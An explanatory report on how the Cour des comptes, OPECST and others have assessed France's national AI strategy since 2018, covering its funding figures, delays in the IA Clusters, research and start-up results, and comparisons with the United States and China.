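# Audits and assessments of France's national AI strategy

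## What is France's AI strategy, and who has assessed it?

France has had a national strategy for artificial intelligence, the *stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (SNIA), since March 2018. The State uses it to fund research centres, computing power, university courses and company projects, and to try to coordinate its ministries' and agencies' work on AI. The strategy is now in its third phase, and each new phase has begun before anyone had fully assessed the previous one. Most of what outsiders know about the strategy's results comes from the Cour des comptes ("the Cour"), the independent national court that audits public spending and evaluates public policies.

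### The three phases

France based its AI strategy on a March 2018 report to the government by Cédric Villani, a mathematician who was then a member of parliament. The report, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, proposed a network of AI institutes and named four priority sectors: health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. It also dealt with work, and according to *Le développement de l'intelligence artificielle*, an explainer from the State's information service Vie publique, Villani feared that workers would lose their know-how and hand over more and more decisions to machines.

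President Emmanuel Macron announced the strategy on 29 March 2018 at an event called "AI for Humanity", as the deputy Philippe Pradal later recalled in a parliamentary question, *Modèle économique 3IA Côte d'Azur*. The strategy had four strands: research and higher education, the opening of data, support for the industries most exposed to AI, and an ethical framework.

Phase 1 (2018–2022) focused in practice on the first of these. The Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the fullest assessment so far, found that this phase left most of the other three aside. In April 2019, an international jury picked four university centres as "3IA institutes" (interdisciplinary institutes for AI), in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and on the Côte d'Azur. Jean Zay, a public supercomputer for AI research, opened the same year.

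The government announced phase 2 in November 2021, but most of its measures started only in 2023, and the Cour usually dates it 2023–2025. The money comes from France 2030, a €54 billion state investment plan from October 2021. Phase 2 aimed to spread AI through the economy, although the Cour notes that nobody clearly wrote this down as the guiding aim. The original priorities were training and research, the spread of AI, and a third group covering embedded AI (AI that runs inside a car or a machine), energy-saving AI and trustworthy AI. After ChatGPT appeared, the government added generative AI as a fourth priority and cut back other items. The nine "IA Clusters", centres of excellence that succeeded and enlarged the 3IA institutes, became the largest item.

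The government presented Phase 3 on 6 February 2025, the month Paris hosted an international AI summit, in the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025). Its four priorities were computing infrastructure, talent, faster adoption and trustworthy AI. Further announcements in the spring and summer changed its outline. In July 2025, the plan "Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI") set 2030 targets for the share of companies using AI: all large French groups, 80% of small and mid-sized companies and half of very small ones. Villani had recommended much of this in 2018. By the Cour's count, about a third of his recommendations had still largely not been carried out in 2025.

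Four bodies appear throughout this report. The national coordinator coordinates the strategy across ministries. The post began in the Prime Minister's services and moved in March 2020 to the *Direction générale des entreprises* (DGE), the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, which handles the part of the policy that concerns companies. The SGPI, the general secretariat for investment, runs France 2030 and signs its investment decisions. Inria, the national research institute for computer science, has coordinated the research part of the strategy since June 2019 and has also coordinated higher education since April 2024.

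### Programmed, committed, paid

French budget documents distinguish three stages of public spending. The State *programmes* money when it sets a sum aside in a plan. It *commits* money when it makes a legal promise to a recipient, for example by signing a contract with a university. It *pays* money when the sum reaches the recipient's account. The last stage can come years after the first, and a minister may announce the money before any of them.

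The scheme "Compétences et métiers d'avenir" ("Skills and jobs of the future") finances new courses, and phase 2 programmed €200 million of it for AI. By 30 June 2025 the State had committed €89 million of that and paid €44 million. Payments were therefore about half of commitments but just over a fifth of the programmed sum. When the Cour gives a rate of consumption for phase 2, it divides payments by commitments, which produces the higher figure.

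### How the Cour works

Two of the three principles that govern the Cour's inquiries are independence and a right of reply, which French lawyers call *contradiction*. The law protects both the institution and the status of its members so that they can reach their conclusions freely. Under the right of reply, the Cour must send every finding and recommendation to the officials responsible, and it cannot make them final until it has considered the answers and, where necessary, heard the officials in person. Before it publishes a report of this kind, it also sends the draft to the ministers and heads of the bodies concerned, and it prints their replies in an annex. Factual errors are unlikely to survive this procedure, which also gives an administration the chance to persuade the Cour to soften a criticism before the public sees it.

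The third principle is collegial decision-making. One or more *rapporteurs* investigate, but a panel of at least three magistrates decides the conclusions. The panel debates the investigation report and each later draft, and one magistrate acts as *contre-rapporteur*, a second reader who checks the quality of the work.

The Cour notified the administrations of its audit for the November 2025 report on 21 February 2025 and investigated from March to May. It examined about twenty bodies, on site and through their documents, and interviewed about fifty people at length. It then received written replies to its provisional findings and held hearings in September. The Cour's third chamber settled the text on 25 September, and a committee under the Cour's First President, Pierre Moscovici, approved it on 6 October. The report covers all three phases, but unevenly, because phases 1 and 2 had results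 to examine while phase 3 was a few months old and consisted mainly of plans.

SCAI's *Report of the Cour des Comptes on the national research strategy* (2023), a notice from Sorbonne University's AI centre, describes an earlier report, of April 2023, as an evaluation *in itinere* (carried out while the policy is still running) that covered only research and higher education. These were the main items in the plan, but research made up only 46% of the money the State finally committed in phase 1, and higher education below doctoral level received none. The rest went to defence and security, the modernisation of public services, and the economy. The Cour acknowledged in 2025 that those parts of phase 1 had never had an evaluation comparable to its own work on research. The evidence on phase 1 is therefore good for a little under half of the money and much weaker for the rest.

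The Cour's recommendations do not bind the government, and the Cour can only publish them and later check whether they were carried out. It made seven in its 2023 report. In an annex to its 2025 report, it judged that the administrations had carried out four of these fully, two partly and one not at all. The one not carried out asked the higher education ministry to estimate how many teachers and researchers with AI training the country would need, and to plan for them. One of the four that were carried out called for shared objectives and indicators for the policy, which were introduced only in 2024. The Cour made ten more recommendations in the 2025 report, the first of which was to replace the national coordinator with a general secretariat for AI under the Prime Minister.

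### The other assessors

Parliament has its own office for assessing scientific and technological choices, OPECST, made up of deputies and senators. In July 2023 the governing bureaux of both chambers took the rare step of jointly asking it to study new developments in AI. OPECST chose four rapporteurs, two from each chamber and all from different political tendencies, who held hearings and made visits. One of them lost her seat in the July 2024 election and so could not sign the report. OPECST's *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024), the minutes of the session that considered the report, records the office's president reminding members that it seeks the widest possible scientific consensus and is no place for party positions.

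In *ChatGPT, et après ?*, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024) cover subjects ranging from the mathematics of neural networks to copyright and the regulation of AI around the world. They give about ten pages to French policy, which they judge lukewarm (*en demi-teinte*). Part of those ten pages deals with the Cour's 2023 evaluation, so where the two agree, their findings may not be independent.

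Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure, and Philippe Aghion, an economist at the Collège de France, co-chaired the AI Commission, which delivered *IA : notre ambition pour la France* to the President in March 2024. The government had asked the Commission to adapt the strategy to the surge in generative AI, according to the minutes of an Assemblée nationale hearing of the two chairs. The report makes recommendations for the future. It also contains observations on the state of French AI, which the Cour uses, but the Cour notes that the report does not present itself as an evaluation of what the State had done since 2018.

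Several other reports each cover one part of the subject. The Cour des comptes' *L’intelligence artificielle dans les politiques publiques* (2024) audited the use of AI inside the economy ministry from 2018 to 2023. Michallet and Garnier's *L’entreprise 5.0* (2026), written for the Senate's business delegation, mainly studied AI in companies but also reviewed the strategy's three phases. Most recently, the state inspectorates for finance, social affairs and administration (IGF, IGAS and IGA, 2026) reported on the deployment of AI in public services.

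| Date | Report | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Cour des comptes, on the research strategy | Research and higher education in phase 1 |
| March 2024 | AI Commission (Bouverot and Aghion) | Proposals for future policy; no evaluation |
| October 2024 | Cour des comptes | AI in the economy ministry, 2018–2023 |
| November 2024 | OPECST (Sabatou and colleagues) | AI in general; about ten pages on French policy |
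| November 2025 | Cour des comptes | Phases 1 and 2, and the plans for phase 3 |
| April 2026 | Senate business delegation (Michallet and Garnier) | AI in companies, with a review of the strategy |
| July 2026 | IGF, IGAS et IGA | AI in public administration |

### Assessment after the decision

The government announced phase 2 in November 2021 without an overall evaluation of phase 1, and seventeen months before the Cour published its report on the research part. The committee that oversees the State's investment programmes published a first mid-course evaluation of France 2030 in June 2023, but that evaluation was not intended to review phase 1.

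In 2025, the government again launched a new phase, phase 3, without a thorough evaluation of the first two or a detailed comparison with other countries' policies. It did have more to go on this time, namely the Cour's work on research and the AI Commission's proposals. The Cour opened its own inquiry fifteen days after the launch.

In the government's defence, AI was changing too fast for an evaluation cycle to keep up. The Cour reports that the national coordinator steered mainly by consulting senior experts, because indicators might soon have gone out of date. A retrospective study in 2021 would have been unlikely to predict ChatGPT. From the end of that year, the State consulted scientists widely for one of the phase 2 research programmes, and they did not see generative AI as a priority either.

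Evaluation could at least have told the government which of its existing schemes worked. The DGE did this for one of them, "Challenges IA", which had developers build AI tools for particular needs of companies and public bodies. It found that the sponsors adopted the technology in only about one case in ten. Such findings are useful and inexpensive to obtain, but nobody had them for most of the strategy when the next phase began.

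The Cour's reports fill part of this gap. They can establish what the State promised and spent, when each scheme started and what it produced. They do not measure causal impact, which would require an estimate of what would have happened in French AI without the strategy. The government was less careful in the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle dossier of February 2025, where it claimed in a chapter title that the strategy has made France a "champion" of AI. The Cour generally writes that the strategy "contributed" to a result, and some of its evidence is testimony. For instance, it counts the network of researchers, start-ups and investors among the strategy's main achievements based on the opinion of many participants and observers. Its figures for what the 3IA institutes produced are estimates by Inria, which coordinates that part of the policy.

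A proper measurement would be hard to make even now. The natural method would be to compare the universities that won a 3IA institute in 2019 with those that applied and lost, but the State later funded the losing group too. The individual AI chairs it funded went in large part to centres outside the 3IA network, including those at Paris-Saclay, a major research university that had lost in 2019. In phase 2, the State also made Paris-Saclay an IA Cluster.

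In its report, the Cour calls for a prompt, in-depth evaluation of the main schemes since 2018 and a study of the best foreign practice. The research funding agency planned to measure the first results of the IA Clusters in 2026. In *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question to the minister for AI in July 2026, the deputy Antoine Valentin was still asking for an account of each objective in phases 1 and 2. His questions included what had become of the goal of capturing 10 to 15% of the world market for embedded AI by 2025.

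## How much did the State spend, and how reliable are the figures?

The State committed about €2.1 billion to the strategy between 2018 and 30 June 2025. Recipients had received less than that by then, but the Cour des comptes gives no exact amount because it reports only commitments for phase 1. The figures for phase 2 are better. Ministers have usually quoted higher totals, some of which measure something else.

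### Phase 1: a total put together afterwards

The government funded phase 1 largely with existing money. Ministries redeployed part of their budgets, and the rest came from general funds, such as two earlier state investment programmes and a fund for modernising public services. This let the government announce and start measures quickly without creating new schemes, but AI often had no separate line in the accounts. When a general innovation fund supported a project that used some AI, someone had to decide how much of the grant to count as spending on the strategy. According to the Cour, this difficulty explains the largest gaps between its figures and the government's published ones.

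The government bodies in charge never kept a complete and rigorous count of what the State programmed, committed and spent in phase 1. When the Cour asked for one in 2025, they had great trouble reconstructing consistent data. The sums below are therefore approximate, as the Cour warns.

| Area (phase 1, 2018–2022) | Programmed, €m | Share | Committed, €m | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | 445 | 29% | 588 | 46% |
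| Defence and security | 410 | 27% | 366 | 29% |
| Public services and data | 154 | 10% | 204 | 16% |
| Economy | 390 | 26% | 114 | 9% |
| Higher education below doctoral level | 128 | 8% | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 1,527 | 100% | 1,272 | 100% |

The shares here are recalculated from the amounts. The Cour reports defence's share of commitments as 27%, but €366 million out of €1,272 million is 29%.

The State committed five-sixths of the total it had planned, but divided the money very differently from the plan. It committed 71% less than planned to the economy, nothing to higher education, and a third more than planned to research.

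Research exceeded its plan by €143 million, and most of the excess seems to come from two networks of applied research institutes. They committed about €160 million to work meant to speed up innovation in companies, four times the 2018 forecast and about €120 million more than planned. The Cour counts this as a success and notes that the work almost always involved AI. However, the spending is hard to attribute to the strategy, since these institutes do such work for companies anyway.

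The armed forces ministry managed the defence money separately, and the Cour found that it was never really integrated into the strategy. The ministry spent an average of €100 million a year on AI projects under the military planning law for 2019–2025, and would presumably have spent much of that even without a civilian AI plan. Excluding defence, phase 1 commitments come to €906 million.

The spending figure for the economy is also not very reliable. The objectives and budget for this part of the strategy changed repeatedly after the government presented them in July 2019. Tracking of spending on two of its main programmes, "grand challenges" on medical diagnosis and on the reliability of AI systems, became patchy after their coordinators left.

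The Cour could not establish a reliable figure for private money, and the government had announced various totals without a rigorous method. The finances of the 3IA institute on the Côte d'Azur suggest why a total is hard to produce. Pradal told the Assemblée nationale in 2023 that the institute had a budget of €51.5 million, a third of which depended on contributions from partner companies. Those contributions needed the research funding agency's approval and could vary considerably from year to year. Companies had signed contracts for €14.5 million. The figure for the institute's private money therefore differs depending on whether one counts expected, contracted or accepted contributions.

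### Phase 2: €1.5 billion announced, €289 million paid

In November 2021 the government announced €2.1 billion for phase 2, of which the State was to provide €1.5 billion. In 2023, under budget pressure, it reallocated money within France 2030, and the strategy's programmed budget ended up at €1,055 million, 30% below the €1.5 billion announced. By 30 June 2025 the State had committed €830 million of this and paid €289 million.

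The best-known figure for phase 2 is a consumption rate of 35%, which is payments divided by commitments (€289 million ÷ €830 million). The State had paid 27% of the programmed budget (€289 million ÷ €1,055 million) and 19% of what the government had announced in 2021. The Cour's summary gives the 35% rate in the same sentence as the €1.1 billion programmed, so a reader could easily conclude that the State had paid about €370 million instead of €289 million.

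| Priority (phase 2, at 30 June 2025) | Programmed, €m | Share of budget | Committed, €m | Paid, €m | Paid ÷ programmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and higher education | 688 | 65% | 525 | 136 | 20% |
| Embedded, energy-saving and trustworthy AI | 221 | 21% | 185 | 95 | 43% |
| Generative AI and computing | 136 | 13% | 109 | 50 | 37% |
| Adoption by companies | 10 | 1% | 10 | 7.5 | 75% |
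| Total (rounded) | 1,055 | 100% | 830 | 289 | 27% |

The extension of the Jean Zay supercomputer (nearly €40 million) and a European microelectronics project (€50 million) make up almost a third of the payments. The State had paid about 21% of the budget for everything else.

The State had not committed about €226 million. Nearly half of this was for the skills scheme "Compétences et métiers d'avenir". Another €40 million was for research chairs that the government had postponed to phase 3. The State had also not yet committed the €36 million for evaluating the safety of AI models, or the €27 million for partnerships between suppliers and users of generative AI, which it awarded only in the summer of 2025.

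Adoption by companies received only 1% of the funding, although this phase was supposed to spread AI through the economy. All of it went to IA Booster, a programme of subsidised advice for small and mid-sized firms run by the public investment bank, Bpifrance. The government had planned €25 million for the programme but cut this to €10 million in 2023. Officials judged that investing in promising French AI start-ups would do more to spread the technology, because those companies could sell their products widely. The share for adoption rises to only 3.5% if the €27 million for generative AI partnerships is included. The strategy provided nothing from 2023 onwards for AI in public services, which had been one of the larger items in phase 1.

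These figures are more reliable than those for phase 1 because the money comes from one source and the SGPI improved its tools for tracking it in 2024. The Cour still found that data from the different bodies did not fully agree. Its count stops at 30 June 2025. Later figures for the strategy should exist, since the SGPI sends Parliament quarterly financial reports, but when ministers announced large sums in 2026, they did not update the figure for what the State had paid.

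### The IA Clusters

The IA Clusters were the largest item in phase 2 and one of the slowest. The government announced them in November 2021, and universities submitted their bids about a year later. The State made its first commitments in November 2024. By then it had cut the budget from €450 million to €360 million and shortened the contracts from seven years to five.

The delay caused trouble for the four existing 3IA institutes, whose funding was due to end in December 2023. In spring 2023, Pradal warned the government that universities and companies could not commit to new chairs without knowing what funding would follow. In May, a junior minister, Sarah El Haïry, promised that the funding would continue without a break and that details would come within weeks. She still gave the phase 2 total as €1.5 billion. The State provided bridging money, but the institutes waited another eighteen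 months for the first commitments under the new scheme.

The Cour attributes the delay partly to the State's wish to examine the projects thoroughly, with several rounds of discussion between applicants and officials, and partly to France 2030's complicated process for approving spending. Other schemes moved faster. The government announced the extension of Jean Zay in June 2023, committed the money that December and had paid almost all of it by mid-2025, though buying equipment is simpler than choosing among universities.

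By 30 June 2025 the State had committed the full €360 million for the clusters and paid €61 million, or 17%. The first commitments were only seven months old, and equal payments spread over five years would have reached about 12% by then. The delay came before the State committed the money, and the payment rate is a poor measure of how fast it has paid since.

The original plan gave the clusters €450 million over seven years, or about €64 million a year, while the final one gave them €360 million over five, or €72 million a year. The shorter period is still a loss. In 2023, the Cour had already criticised the four-year funding of the 3IA institutes as too short compared with, for example, that of German centres. In 2025, it found that the clusters' money mainly pays for temporary staff. A university that wants to create permanent posts needs to know what funding it will have after the fifth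 year.

### Did the State invest €2.5 billion?

In the February 2025 dossier of the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, the government claimed more than €2.5 billion of investment in "research and technology" since 2018. It divided this into €1.5 billion for phase 1 and €1 billion for phase 2, but did not explain how it calculated either sum.

The programmed budgets of the two phases add up to €2,582 million (1,527 + 1,055). Commitments add up to about €2,100 million (1,272 + 830), even including those made in the months after the dossier came out. The government's total is therefore almost certainly programmed money. The dossier's wording supports this inference, since it describes phase 1 as "endowed with" (*dotée de*) €1.5 billion, a term used for budgets.

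If so, the €2.5 billion includes €128 million for university courses that the State never funded, and €276 million for the economy that it did not commit to that purpose. The State had actually paid far less by 30 June 2025, at most €1.56 billion (€1,272 million + €289 million), even assuming it paid everything it committed in phase 1.

Like the government, the Cour uses "invested" loosely. It writes in its chapter headings that the State "invested" €1.3 billion in phase 1 and €1.1 billion in phase 2, although the first sum is commitments and the second is a programmed budget.

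The Cour also compares the two phases by yearly average. The State committed about €250 million a year in phase 1 (2018–2022), against €310 million planned, and €280 million a year in phase 2 (2023–2025), against €520 million planned. The second comparison is harsher than it needs to be, because the €520 million is based on the 2021 announcement rather than the reduced budget, which averages about €350 million a year. The €280 million is also low because the Cour divided the commitments by three years, although the State had made them in two and a half. Dividing by two and a half gives about €330 million a year, which is more than in phase 1 but still well below the amount announced.

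### €3.4 billion, €109 billion and €655 million

France 2030 as a whole had committed an estimated €3.4 billion to AI by the end of 2024, about four times the commitments of phase 2. The estimate comes from "Convergence IA", an exercise in which the SGPI tries to link the AI strategy with the plan's other programmes. These include investments in cloud computing, electronics, telecommunications networks and energy, particularly nuclear power, which the Cour describes as "enabling" technologies for AI. The estimate covers spending considered relevant to AI, and how much of a chip factory or a power project to count is a matter of judgement. The €3.4 billion cannot be added to the strategy's budget because it already includes the strategy's own France 2030 money.

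The strategy's budget leaves out a good deal of public spending on AI. Since 2018 the research funding agency has given €340 million to 720 AI projects through its ordinary competitions, outside the strategy. In September 2025 the armed forces opened Asgard, a classified supercomputer that cost €600 million, about twice what the State had paid out for all of phase 2 by that summer. The Cour recommended in 2023 that the government bring its AI policy together in one budget document. Two years later the government had such a document for the strategy's France 2030 money, but not for the whole public effort. Nobody has calculated the true total, which is probably well above €2.1 billion in commitments.

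The €109 billion that President Macron's government promoted at the Paris summit in February 2025 is private investment announced for the following years, mainly in data centres and computing, rather than state spending. Valentin listed it beside the €655 million of June 2026 in his question to the minister, but only the second sum is public money. Public and private funding are not always easy to separate, however. Bpifrance, for example, is a partner in the joint venture for a planned 1.4-gigawatt AI campus, together with an Emirati investment fund and two large AI companies. The government has also promised the AI sector another kind of public support, €10 billion through Bpifrance by 2029, partly in the form of company stakes that the bank may later sell.

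State funding for phase 3 looked modest at first. The sums the Cour lists for the main new measures total €335 million, but €210 million of that was not new. The State's cloud computing strategy already included €170 million, and the other €40 million was for the chairs postponed from phase 2. In November 2025, the Cour warned that the announced funding was far below that of the first two phases.

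Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced another €655 million for AI on 16 June 2026. According to Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026), the money comes under France 2030 and will support infrastructure, computing capacity, research, companies and industrial sectors. Xinhua doesn't give a breakdown. The sum equals 62% of the programmed budget for phase 2, so it could considerably change the Cour's assessment of phase 3. But France 2030 has a fixed total, so the "additional" money may come from other fields' share of the plan.

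Lecornu announced a chatbot for about a million state employees on the same day, and news reports differ on whether the €655 million pays for it. Stanciuc's summary in *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* (2026) includes the chatbot in the sum, while franceinfo's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* (2026) and Xinhua present it as a further measure. The difference could be large, because the State's digital directorate had estimated that basic generative AI services for all public employees, together with wider use of the ministries' most mature AI tools, would cost about €100 million a year from 2026. In November 2025, the Cour noted that no budget provided for this.

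## What did the strategy achieve, and how does France compare with the United States and China?

The strategy's clearest results are in research. France now has a network of university AI centres and a public supercomputer that researchers use heavily. Since 2023 it has also gained a strong group of generative AI companies, though only in small part because of state grants. The strategy did much less for ordinary companies, courses outside computer science and public services. France is among the leading European countries on most measures but remains far behind the United States and China in scale.

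### Research

In April 2023, the Cour des comptes concluded that prioritising research had kept France from falling behind. It also judged that adopting a strategy had sent a strong political signal, and that the centres of excellence had begun to organise a field that France had not previously treated as a separate discipline. However, it found that the centres needed to work together more closely and that their funding was too short-term to have much leverage. The Cour based these findings on informed judgement and did not measure the strategy's effects.

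According to the 2025 report, the four 3IA institutes have 150 chairs (research programmes, each led by a senior scientist): 48 in Paris, 47 on the Côte d'Azur, 31 in Grenoble and 24 in Toulouse. Inria estimates that in four years the institutes brought together more than 500 researchers, funded nearly 500 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers and trained over 13,000 people a year. The State also funded 43 chairs outside the institutes. These figures measure activity, and some of these researchers would have worked on AI anyway. The evidence of quality is slightly better for the phase 2 research programme, whose teams have had nearly 90 conference papers accepted, two-thirds of them at leading conferences.

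Only 8% of the 3IA chairs, about 12 of the 150, are international, and the Cour found that the "Choose France" scheme for attracting researchers from abroad fell short of its ambitions. Some of those involved blamed low salaries and a lack of help with settling in France. Keeping researchers is also difficult because the centres rely on temporary contracts and companies pay AI specialists far more than universities can. A university that wants a permanent AI lecturer usually has to take the post from another subject.

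Companies have shown more interest than the State expected. Each IA Cluster had to find private co-funding of at least 20%, and seven of the nine report between 20% and 48%. For the other two, Paris-Saclay and the Côte d'Azur, the Cour lists 220% and 222%, which may be misprints for 22%. Either way, all nine reached the minimum, which the Cour takes as a sign of real demand. The partners include Meta and Huawei as well as French industrial groups, so part of the benefit may go to foreign competitors.

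Some French successes owe little to the strategy. Scikit-learn, which the Cour describes as the most widely used machine-learning library in the world, existed well before 2018. Phase 2 provided €7.9 million to develop it and related software and to help a start-up build a business around them.

### BLOOM and the turn to generative AI

In 2022, an international research collaboration called BigScience released BLOOM, a large language model it had trained on the Jean Zay supercomputer. The Cour considers BLOOM a scientific success that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3. But no one turned it into anything comparable to ChatGPT. The Cour attributes this to weak governance, since nobody had the job of following the project closely and assembling a consortium of companies with enough money.

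This is probably only part of the explanation. BLOOM came out two years after GPT-3, and OpenAI had spent much of that time training its models to follow instructions, which helped make ChatGPT useful to the public. BigScience was an open scientific project that had not set out to build a product. A stronger steering body could have found money and partners, but it would also have needed to see what kind of product to build, which few people anywhere did.

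At the beginning of 2023, France had only one company working on generative AI models. The government then made generative AI a priority, and the national coordinator met many founders before they had created their companies. Within months, about ten French companies were active in the field, with products for text, images, voice and software agents. The Cour considers this shift a success and reports that several rankings put France first in Europe for generative AI, ahead of the United Kingdom. It also notes that France is one of seven countries with a model among the world's 200 best. This is a weaker claim, since a country would need only one model in 200th place to be included.

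State grants can't have paid for much of this growth. The main scheme, for shared generative AI resources such as open models, made its first commitments in June 2024 and had paid out €9 million by mid-2025, whereas French AI start-ups raised nearly €2 billion in 2024 alone. The State may have helped more by training researchers, giving them cheap or free computing time and encouraging founders to stay in France, but these effects are hard to measure.

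The Cour also counts more than 1,000 French AI start-ups, twice as many as in 2021. Sixteen companies worth over a billion dollars "integrate" AI into what they offer, a description that could include firms whose main business is not AI. France attracts more foreign AI investment projects than any other European country, although this ranking does not account for the projects' size.

France has also done well in trustworthy AI and energy-saving AI. It won all five of the EU's calls for AI testing facilities, where developers can check their systems in fields such as health and farming. A French reference framework for energy-saving AI is on its way to becoming an international standard. Results for embedded AI are weaker. Large companies are adopting it quickly, but the Cour found that French makers of its hardware struggle to stand out from foreign competitors and to raise money.

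### Adoption by companies

"Challenges IA" was one of two schemes that tried to bring AI into organisations that do not specialise in it. It ran only about a dozen projects, for ten companies and seven public bodies, so its adoption rate of one in ten means one or two adoptions. According to the Cour, the rate was low because nobody had rigorously tested whether the tools were robust enough for the sponsor's intended use.

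The other scheme, IA Booster, took small and mid-sized firms through several stages. More than 20,000 people attended its webinars and online courses, and nearly 1,000 firms completed an online self-assessment. About 700 then began a subsidised study of how they could use AI, and about 120 went on to choose a tool and plan its introduction. The studies always found simple and inexpensive uses. A planned final stage, in which consultants would have helped firms test the chosen tool, never started for lack of money. The Cour therefore gives no count of the firms that carried out their plans.

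The Cour thinks the firms would not otherwise have considered AI so quickly or systematically. But the national coordinator's team judged the impact limited, because individual consulting is hard to expand and because it doubted that the scheme corrected a real market failure. The government nevertheless included a similar study, with 40% of the cost subsidised, in its July 2025 plan "Osez l'IA".

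It is not clear how many French firms use AI. "Osez l'IA" uses a baseline of 13% of small and mid-sized companies, while a June 2025 Bpifrance survey of their managers found 32%. The Cour quotes both figures without reconciling them. The distance to the government's target of 80% by 2030 depends on which one is used. A firm could also count as a user because a few employees consult a chatbot.

People in France have taken up AI quickly without much help from the strategy. The Cour cites a November 2025 Microsoft report that places France among the five countries where AI use is most widespread, and attributes this partly to informal channels. French companies do not appear particularly advanced in the Cour's international comparisons. Low use of cloud computing may be one obstacle, since companies often get access to generative AI through their cloud provider. Only 30% of French companies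 used cloud computing in 2024, compared with 45% in Germany and over 70% in the Nordic countries.

### Training and public services

The strategy concentrated on training AI specialists. The IA Clusters aim to raise the number of people they train each year from 39,200 in 2023 to 101,600 in 2030. The Cour found far less training for the lawyers, doctors and accountants whose work AI is changing. The skills scheme "Compétences et métiers d'avenir" funds some courses that combine AI with another subject, but they are a small minority and nobody tracks their number precisely.

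Some of the broader plans never started. The State cancelled a €77 million research programme on digital technology and education after more than two years of preparation, although the Prime Minister had announced its launch in October 2021. Inria proposed a common platform for continuing education in digital skills but found no funding. In July 2025, a mission on AI in university teaching estimated that its recommendations would cost €300–500 million over the first five years, and the Cour reported that no budget covered this. A third of the Villani recommendations remained largely undone, including some on training.

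The Cour considers the public administration late overall in using AI. In phase 1, the State supported 46 AI projects in public bodies, including tools to detect fake online reviews and to remove names from court decisions. The Cour found the projects interesting but isolated, with little effect on how the administration works.

A legal and political dispute delayed the Health Data Hub, which received about €80 million in phase 1. The hub was supposed to bring together the health data of everyone treated in France so that researchers could, among other things, train medical AI. The government chose an American company to host the data. In October 2020, the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, said it could not entirely rule out requests for access from American intelligence services. The government promised to move the platform to a European host within two years but missed that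 deadline. In July 2025 it announced a tender for a host free of foreign control, with service to begin in summer 2026. The Cour criticises both the delay and the debate, because officials concentrated on who should host the data and never weighed the risks against the possible benefits for patients.

The economy ministry has been quicker than some others to adopt AI. In its October 2024 audit, the Cour counted 35 AI programmes that the ministry had deployed since 2015, for example to detect fraud and spot companies in difficulty. The Cour's main concerns were oversight and the measurement of productivity gains.

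The State's digital directorate has had mixed results with its own tools. In 2023 it tested a chatbot to assist the staff of France Services, the local offices that help people with official paperwork, and found serious problems with the quality of the answers and the tracing of sources. A later service, Albert API, gives public bodies access to open AI models. More than 200 digital products use it, but together they send only 10,000 requests a day, or about 50 each. In February 2025 the government asked ministries to write AI plans for presentation that June. The plans lacked "satisfactory substance", in the Cour's words, so the government did not present them.

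### Computing power

Jean Zay opened in 2019 with 16 petaflop/s (one petaflop/s is a million billion calculations per second). Summit, an American government machine of the same period, had 200, and Switzerland's Piz Daint had 25. Extensions raised Jean Zay to 37 petaflop/s in 2022 and later to 126, still less than two-thirds of what Summit had in 2019. These ratings are a rough guide to AI performance, because they usually measure more precise arithmetic than AI training uses.

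The Jean Zay supercomputer has been a success for its users. Researchers who publish their work openly can use it for free, and a team of engineers helps them adapt their programs. The Cour says this combination of computing and technical support inspired the EU's "AI Factories" programme. The machine's waste heat also warms the equivalent of 1,500 homes. But demand for Jean Zay is more than five times its capacity, even after the latest extension.

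The next machine, Alice Recoque, is in the exascale class (at least 1,000 petaflop/s). In November 2025 the Cour expected it to be built by the end of 2026, with European co-funding. France aims to increase its public capacity about sixfold, to 1,200 petaflop/s. The European Commission is already planning "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, four times as powerful as machines of Alice Recoque's class. The Cour concludes that the State can no longer pay for most of the computing France needs. In its view, the State's task will increasingly be to negotiate access to private machines for researchers and smaller companies.

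### France beside the United States and China

The Cour writes that France can compare itself with its competitors on most AI innovations, "the United States and China aside". The Cour doesn't systematically measure the gap with those two countries. It praises French generative AI explicitly on a European scale, and it describes Europe as still far behind both countries.

France attracts far less private AI investment than the United States or China. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, which the Cour cites on technical progress, put private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. French start-ups raised nearly €2 billion that year, about a fiftieth of the American figure and less than a quarter of the Chinese one. The United States has only about five times France's population, so the gap remains large per person. The comparison with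 China probably understates China's lead, because private investment figures leave out much of what the Chinese state spends.

The same index counted 40 notable AI models from American organisations in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from the whole of Europe. France can therefore lead Europe in generative AI with very few notable models.

Data centres show a similar pattern. The Cour quotes Microsoft's estimates of 54 gigawatts of installed capacity in the United States, 32 in China and 12 in the European Union, with no separate figure for France. It also says the United States and China have 86% of the world total. That percentage is probably too high, because it would leave only about 2 gigawatts for the rest of the world outside the EU, but the ranking of the three is not in doubt.

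In March 2024, the experts on France's AI Commission recommended about €5 billion of public investment a year for five years, at least fifteen times what the State was committing through phase 2 of the strategy. A 2026 Sénat report includes a section on the "asymmetry" of AI investment in its discussion of European strategy, which makes sense because France could hardly match American spending alone.

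The Cour points to two funding problems that an AI strategy can't solve by itself. European capital markets struggle to finance the largest funding rounds, and Europe has few equivalents of the big technology companies that provided much of the money in the United States. France also depends on foreign suppliers. Three American companies dominate its cloud market, and the Cour reports general agreement that trying to catch up with the leading makers of AI chips would be unrealistic. It recommends focusing on a few parts of the supply chain where France has an advantage.

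### What the rankings measure

The Cour cites two international rankings as evidence of French progress. It says France rose from 13th place in the Global AI Index published in September 2024 to fifth in September 2025. The starting date appears to be wrong, because Tortoise Media, which compiled the index, ranked France 13th in June 2023 and already had it fifth in September 2024. The IA Clusters, the largest scheme of phase 2, cannot have caused the rise, since the State made its first commitments to them in November 2024. The new generative AI companies and their investors more likely explain it, as research centres rarely change a country's position so quickly.

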